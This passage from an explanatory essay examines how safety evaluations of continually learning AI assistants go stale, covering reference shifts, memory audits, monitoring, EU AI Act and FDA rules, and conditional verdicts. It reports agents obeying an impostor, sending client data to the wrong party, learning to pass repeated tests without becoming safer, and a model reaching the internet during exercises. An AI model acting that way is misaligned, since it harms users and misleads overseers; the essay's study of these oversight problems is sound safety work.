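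Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections. They accept that every general-purpose learning system may be prone to chaos and multiple attractors, and say that only experiments can settle the question. They doubt that testers could repeat their tests after every learning step, as in older research on systems that learn one defined task after another, because a general-purpose system has too many tasks and users. They agree that testers have a similar aim when they explore a model's possible behaviour by attacking or fine-tuning it before release, but argue that those tests ignore information about how people will use the system.

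Filters on a system's outputs may not be enough to catch changes after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that filters will still catch clearly harmful outputs, but developers calibrate them on the released version, so they may miss behaviour that appears later. Reference shifts add to the problem because an email with a client list attached looks the same whether it goes to Ruth or to the supplier. To tell the two cases apart, a filter would need information about who the recipient is and what he may see. A check on user IDs can supply some of that, but only for relationships that somebody has recorded.

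### Testing again after release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an evaluation of a learning system as having a half-life. If each session carried an independent 0.1% chance that an assistant would come to mistake who its user is, the original verdict would still hold for half of all assistants after about 693 sessions. The cases do not follow such a regular decline. Some agents overgeneralised after a single exchange, while the customer-service agent failed only after a long stable period. A developer would therefore need evidence before choosing a half-life.

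The Initiative suggests requiring a learning system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and retesting it if it moves further away. This depends on a measure that catches small but important changes, such as one wrong line about the account holder in a long memory file. Logs of what the system has learned would at least help someone find that line afterwards.

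It also suggests keeping safety behaviour in stable components, separate from those that learn. Chan discusses a related idea, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web whose central parts rarely change, but notes that a model's skills may be hard to isolate. Even a perfect separation would protect only the criterion. If developers locked "serve the user" into the stable part, the learning part would still determine who the user was. Ash, for example, still had the right idea of an owner when it obeyed an impostor.

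A system that learns from repeated tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. But a developer can produce the same result by adjusting the system until it passes a fixed set of questions, so the questions also need to change. Checking the system's internal features after every update would be faster, and the Initiative sees promise in it, but a probe's readings can reverse during a single conversation.

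Chan lists two existing methods that might still work. One is to run classifiers on a system's activity while people use it. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks that behaviour stays the same when a tester changes something that shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws at night as it does during the day, and testers can check this even after the laws have changed.

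In the same way, a tester could take a request that the assistant refused from one supplier and resend it in the name of another with the same permissions. If the assistant now agrees, the tester can tell that it is being inconsistent without a full list of what each supplier may do. But an assistant that treats every supplier as its user would pass this test. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be sufficient.

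### Readable and bounded updates

How often a system needs new tests depends a good deal on how it stores what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will remain informative for systems that learn through text and can't move far from the version that testers examined. A filter can check what such a system kept, as well as what people showed it. If the system has changed too much, the developer can delete its memories and return to a version that was already tested.

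Readable notes also make it easier to imitate months of use. With users' permission, a developer could collect real memory files and load them into the next model before release. These files would contain history that synthetic ones lack, but an older model would have written them, and the new model might have written something different.

However, people who can read an agent's memory may still be unable to tell how the agent will use it, as the experiments by Liang and colleagues showed with narrowly worded notes. Limiting the size of a memory does not limit its effects either, since an assistant that can store only a page of text has room for "the supplier speaks for Ruth". The main advantage of text is that people can find such a line, delete it and run the same task again to see whether it was the cause.

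Unlimited opaque updates remove most of these options, but developers may still want them for the hardest work. The essay quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can learn the way people do when they invent whole new fields, and then further fields that build on those. If they can, he argues, they will have to update their weights, because a context window would have to hold centuries of interconnected material unlike anything in their original training, and models cope badly with large amounts of such material. The essay accepts that tasks such as cancer research might require weight updates but suggests that readable and bounded learning may be enough for most jobs. If so, the office assistant has little need for the riskier opaque updates.

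Redwood Research suggests some precautions that take fewer resources, such as keeping several separate memories, running some copies without memory, and deleting memories from time to time. These limit how long a wrong belief lasts and how far it spreads, but they can also delete the instruction that would have protected Ruth. Redwood Research also recommends repeating audits during use, but notes that this takes substantial resources and that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model.

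### What the law requires of systems that learn

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already has a rule for systems that keep learning. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

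Under the EU AI Act's *Article 43*, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The EU AI Act's *Recital 128* (2024) adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) interprets this to mean that learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks. (CERRE is a research centre on regulation, and Apple and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to this series of papers.)

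The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending law mainly moved the deadlines, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

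Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from managers' decisions. The company states in advance that accuracy will stay above 85% and that error rates for men and women will differ by no more than three percentage points. If learning widens that gap to five points, the change falls outside the plan and the rule should catch it. But if the tool gradually learns to treat "a suitable applicant" as "someone this manager will like", and the company measures accuracy as agreement with managers, measured accuracy may even improve. The tool would stay within its limits even though its goal had come to refer to different people.

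CERRE points out that providers can choose how much future change the initial assessment covers. A broad plan avoids later reassessments, so providers have a reason to write one. The protection the rule gives therefore depends largely on how closely someone examines the plan.

A hospital example from CERRE comes even closer to a reference shift. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another monitors them afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for those the first system rated high-risk. The provider of the first system then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the cut-off for "high-risk" is 10%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12% to 8%. She now gets the less sensitive alarm. "High-risk patient" now refers to a different group from the one on which the second provider tested its alarms, although nobody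 has changed the second system. CERRE concludes that the update would probably not count as a substantial modification by itself, even though the combined system may have become riskier.

The rule does even less for general-purpose assistants, because most have never had a conformity assessment to compare them against. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to tidy her inbox and it starts ranking the job applications it finds there. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, but nobody decided to use the assistant for it. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. It is also unclear whether a new line in a memory file counts as a change to the system.

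In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the maker will test and introduce each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The plan should catch an update that fails its agreed test, but it would be less effective if the standard used in the test had changed. For example, doctors who see a program's suggestions may begin to label scans as the program does, and the maker may then use those labels to test the next version.

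Both approaches work best for changes that somebody can describe beforehand and measure the same way throughout. Monitoring after approval would cover some of the other changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to combine such monitoring with standard tests while a medical device learns.

### A verdict with conditions and an expiry date

A verdict on a learning system can still be useful if it states where it applies and when it expires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends that evaluations report how long they remain valid and what should trigger new tests. Such a verdict for Ruth's assistant might look like the following example, which uses invented figures.

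| Part of the verdict | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System | One fixed set of weights with a readable memory of up to 400 notes | An update or a larger memory takes it outside the tested range |
| Conditions | One owner, whom a separate program identifies by user ID; no memory shared with other assistants | The assistant can't be the only judge of who its owner is |
| Finding | No client data sent to the wrong person in 300 simulated histories of 100 sessions each | It concerns a specific goal and a specific failure |
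| Expiry | After 100 sessions | Nobody has observed the assistant for longer |
| Triggers | A new owner, a new tool, a rewritten summary of its memory, or a wrong answer about who may receive client data | Each can change what the goal refers to |
| Response | Stop sending files outside the firm, restore the last tested memory and test again | The risk should not continue while testers investigate |

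A tester who finds no failures in 300 independent histories of 100 sessions each can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar histories would contain one. If 10,000 firms use the agent, up to about 100 could still see a failure in their first 100 sessions. This bound applies only to those first 100 sessions, and it assumes that the simulated histories resemble real ones.

The triggers should depend as much as possible on records outside the agent. An assistant that has mistaken the supplier for Ruth won't report that its owner has changed, but a program that compares user IDs can detect the mistake. Changes of criterion are harder to catch this way, because the assistant may decide to serve more people while every ID is still correct. To catch those changes, the developer would need to run regular tests with known answers, such as a request from a second supplier who should not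 receive the list.

An expiry date would not have prevented the security incidents, since each of those changes happened within one run. A condition on the verdict might have prevented them. If the verdict on Mythos 5 had applied only to isolated test environments, a program could have tried to reach the internet before each exercise and blocked the exercise if it connected. That check would have exposed the faulty set-up before the model had to work out whether the internet was real.

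A safety verdict that holds only under stated conditions takes more work to produce than a simple pass and gives less assurance. A developer could also add so many conditions that almost no customer would meet them, so buyers would need to know how much ordinary use the verdict covers. For example, if half of customers share one memory among several assistants, a verdict that excludes shared memory leaves that half with an untested system.
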